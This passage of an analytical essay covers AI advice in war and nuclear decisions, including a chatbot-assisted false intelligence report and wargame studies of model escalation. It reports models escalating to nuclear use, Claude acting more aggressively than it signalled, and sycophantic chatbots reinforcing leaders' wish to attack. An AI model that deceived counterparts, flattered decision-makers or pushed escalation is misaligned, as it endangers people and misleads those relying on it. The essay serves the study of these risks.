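Judging from these cases, boarding the ship would probably not have started a war by itself, and a search would have shown that the report was wrong. But China is much stronger than it was in the 1990s, and the boarding would have taken place near a war zone, where a Chinese warship might have come to the vessel's aid or a sailor might have fired. The case shows that an AI error can bring the United States close to using force against a country it is not fighting, though it is unclear from this case how close the two countries came to war.

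It also does not show that AI makes intelligence worse overall. The public knows about this report because four people talked to CNN. Nobody outside the government knows how many other false reports chatbots have helped to write, how many of those were caught early, or how often analysts make the same kind of mistake without AI, as they did with the Yinhe.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have tested whether language models also give dangerous advice when their facts are right. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), an early test, had national security experts and language models play the same crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Those models are now several generations old. Three later studies use newer models or far more trials, but none has people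 respond to the same situations.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent was not told that this was an accident.

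In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one side reached the level of threatening an all-out attack. The losing side never chose any of the eight options involving a concession. Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

The figure for nuclear use may be too high. Payne ranks the threat of an all-out attack above the limited use of nuclear weapons, and his count seems to include every action ranked at or above limited use. A player that went straight from conventional fighting to that threat would then be counted as using nuclear weapons, even if it never fired one.

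Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. Without a deadline, it rarely went beyond nuclear alerts and demonstrations, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won six games out of eight. Payne says he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios. But the result matters for crises, because a test without deadlines would have made the model look safe.

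GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident made its choice more extreme. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. Claude never did. Its minor actions matched its public signals 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels of escalation, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled, so an opponent that trusted it because of its early record would have made a serious mistake.

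Players could win these games, and those who showed restraint usually lost. The instructions also pushed the models towards risk. They gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated may have been playing its role well. Payne's results are therefore better evidence of what models can do in such a role than of what they would recommend to a president.

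### Asking models for a recommendation

CSIS and the data company Scale AI came closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, about half on whether to escalate a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, then put each version to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

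In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, and threats and use together made up 8 per cent of the answers from the Chinese model ERNIE and 23 per cent of those from GLM, another Chinese model.

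GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different results. In Payne's study, the models played many turns against an opponent and could lose, whereas in the benchmark they picked one recommendation from a short list. How people set up a system may affect its advice at least as much as which model they buy.

The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not others. In those cases, whether a leader saw a nuclear option could depend on which answer the staff happened to receive. Staff would discover the inconsistency if they asked five times and compared the answers, but they might not have time or think to do it. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended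 nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and his colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten early use to deter a stronger enemy. But an American planner who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might overestimate its readiness to use nuclear weapons. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike had less effect, adding at most about 8 percentage points.

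Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, studied what makes a model favour starting a conventional war. He described five possible interventions, partly modelled on recent conflicts, to GPT-4o mini and asked it to score each from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). He varied seven facts in every combination, which made 640 versions, and ran each one 100 times. The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50.

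| Fact in the scenario | Low value | High value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Invader's military deaths in the first month | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
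| Civilian deaths in the first month | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Open for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

Chupilkin finds it worrying that public support and the chance of victory mattered more than any single cost. The comparison is not quite fair, because the size of each effect depends on the values he chose. A rise in support from 25 to 65 per cent is a large change in public opinion, while the extra economic loss could be as little as 3 per cent of GDP. A threatened loss of 20 per cent might have changed the score much more. Together, the four costs lower the score by about 29 points, which more than cancels out the effect of strong public support.

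He also tried one scenario on four other models and calls the results remarkably consistent. Domestic support raised every model's score, but the models differed in other ways. GPT-4o averaged only 2, compared with 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A better chance of victory made Claude slightly less willing to invade, and a closing window of opportunity raised its score by 19 points. All of these models are old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

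The experiment is more useful as a warning about the inputs to such a system. GPT-4o mini relied on the chance of victory it was given, which it had no way to check. If overconfident generals supply that figure, a model that reacts this way will recommend war more strongly, and a leader may mistake its recommendation for independent support of the generals' view.

Tests like these can be run thousands of times at little cost. They can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline, the country it is advising or a repeated question, but not that a real leader would take the advice. Nothing is at stake for a model in a simulated war, and most of these tests leave out the allies, advisers and private messages to the enemy that affect real crises. On a sample of questions, Jensen and his colleagues also gave models the option of writing their own answer. The models often combined diplomacy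 with pressure or attached conditions to an action, so a fixed list of answers may make their advice look blunter than it would be in use.

### Whether leaders would take the advice

Presidents often ignore advisers, and they could ignore AI advice too. Trump, for example, attacked Iran despite his advisers' warnings. Singer's point about leaders' confidence in their own judgement suggests that AI advice would seldom persuade a reluctant leader to start a war.

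Confident leaders are more likely to accept advice that supports what they already want to do, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users can provide plenty of it. AI may therefore contribute to war more by weakening the doubts of leaders who already favour an attack than by changing leaders' minds.

AI can also mislead leaders who never ask a chatbot for advice, because they must rely on others for facts such as what a ship is carrying. Erskine and Miller warn that the person who formally makes a decision may end up only approving conclusions they can neither understand nor check. This matters for nuclear weapons too, despite the promises to keep humans in control of launches. The ship case partly supports the warning, since the officers preparing the operation did not at first know that AI had helped to write the report. It also suggests the problem has a limit, because officials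 could find the error once they examined the underlying intelligence. They could not have done the same with a model's unexplained estimate that an enemy had a 70 per cent chance of attacking.

Other contributors to the special issue expect AI to affect governments more slowly. Logan observes that democracies keep records of how they decide to go to war, which investigators can later use to hold leaders responsible. If a chatbot's output replaces part of the discussion behind a decision, the records may no longer explain it. Erskine and Davis argue that relying on AI could make governments worse at learning from experience and less responsive to criticism from other countries. Renic fears that leaders who hand difficult questions to software will lose the moral judgement that decisions about war require. These are reasoned predictions that would take years of observation to test. Lushenko,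 by contrast, ran an experiment on which features of an AI system affect US military officers' trust in it for strategic decisions.

*Promise or peril?* (McCauley 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, also concerns gradual change. McCauley argues that AI decision-support tools could alter how armed forces weigh violence and choose targets, and so shift the accepted limits on using force. This could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. For example, if commanders got used to software that always had a list of possible strikes ready, attacking might start to seem like a normal response to a crisis. But limits on force also change for political reasons, so it would be hard to tell how much AI had contributed.

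*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise predicts that psychology and organisational habits will matter more than the technology itself. If so, two armed forces could buy the same model and face very different risks. One might require a named analyst to check every claim against its source, while the other rewards whoever finishes first.

### How AI could correct misperceptions

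People misjudge their enemies even without AI. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were wrong, and the United States invaded five months later. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came largely from one defector, known as Curveball, whose German handlers had doubts about him. Software that traced each claim to its source could have shown officials how little evidence they had. This would have made the case for invading harder to present, but it might not have prevented the war, since many historians think the Bush administration had already decided to remove Saddam Hussein.

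In the special issue edited by Erskine and Miller, Vold makes a broader case for AI advice. She suggests that software could help commanders narrow down their options and picture how events might unfold, and that it could offset human weaknesses such as tiredness and emotion. These benefits seem most likely in a long crisis, when officials have slept badly for days and may have stopped considering alternatives. But the benefits depend on the software being steady when people are not, and the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark gives reason to doubt this for the models it tested.

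The most ambitious use of AI advice is predicting attacks. According to Fortune (2024), the American company Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80 per cent certainty. If governments could forecast attacks this well, they would have time to prepare or negotiate and would be less likely to mistake a military exercise for an invasion.

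One correct forecast doesn't show that a system is reliable. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then withdrawn some of them without invading. A system that put the chance of an invasion at 80 per cent every time troops gathered would have looked just as impressive in 2022, but would have raised a false alarm the year before. To distinguish a reliable system from one like this, a government needs a record of all the system's warnings, including those that no attack followed.

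An accurate warning also has to reach someone who can use it. By late 2021, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia might invade Ukraine. The United States warned Moscow against it and told its allies, some of whom did not believe the warning, but Russia attacked anyway. Vladimir Putin most needed a better forecast, because he seems to have expected a quick victory. Software might have given him the assessment his subordinates were afraid to give, but it would have needed honest data on the Russian and Ukrainian armies, much of which would have come from those same subordinates.

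Good forecasts could also prevent wars that start because two governments disagree about who would win. But both governments would have to trust the forecasts, and each would have reason to feed the other's software false data. Forecasts also wouldn't solve commitment problems, in which governments can't trust each other to keep an agreement.

Invasions are also so rare that a forecasting system might take decades to build a useful record. Rhombus says it warns government customers of imminent North Korean missile launches too, and these happen often enough to test its warnings. Success there would be encouraging, but satellites may be able to see preparations for a launch. Predicting a war may depend on a decision that a leader has discussed with only a few people or has not yet made.
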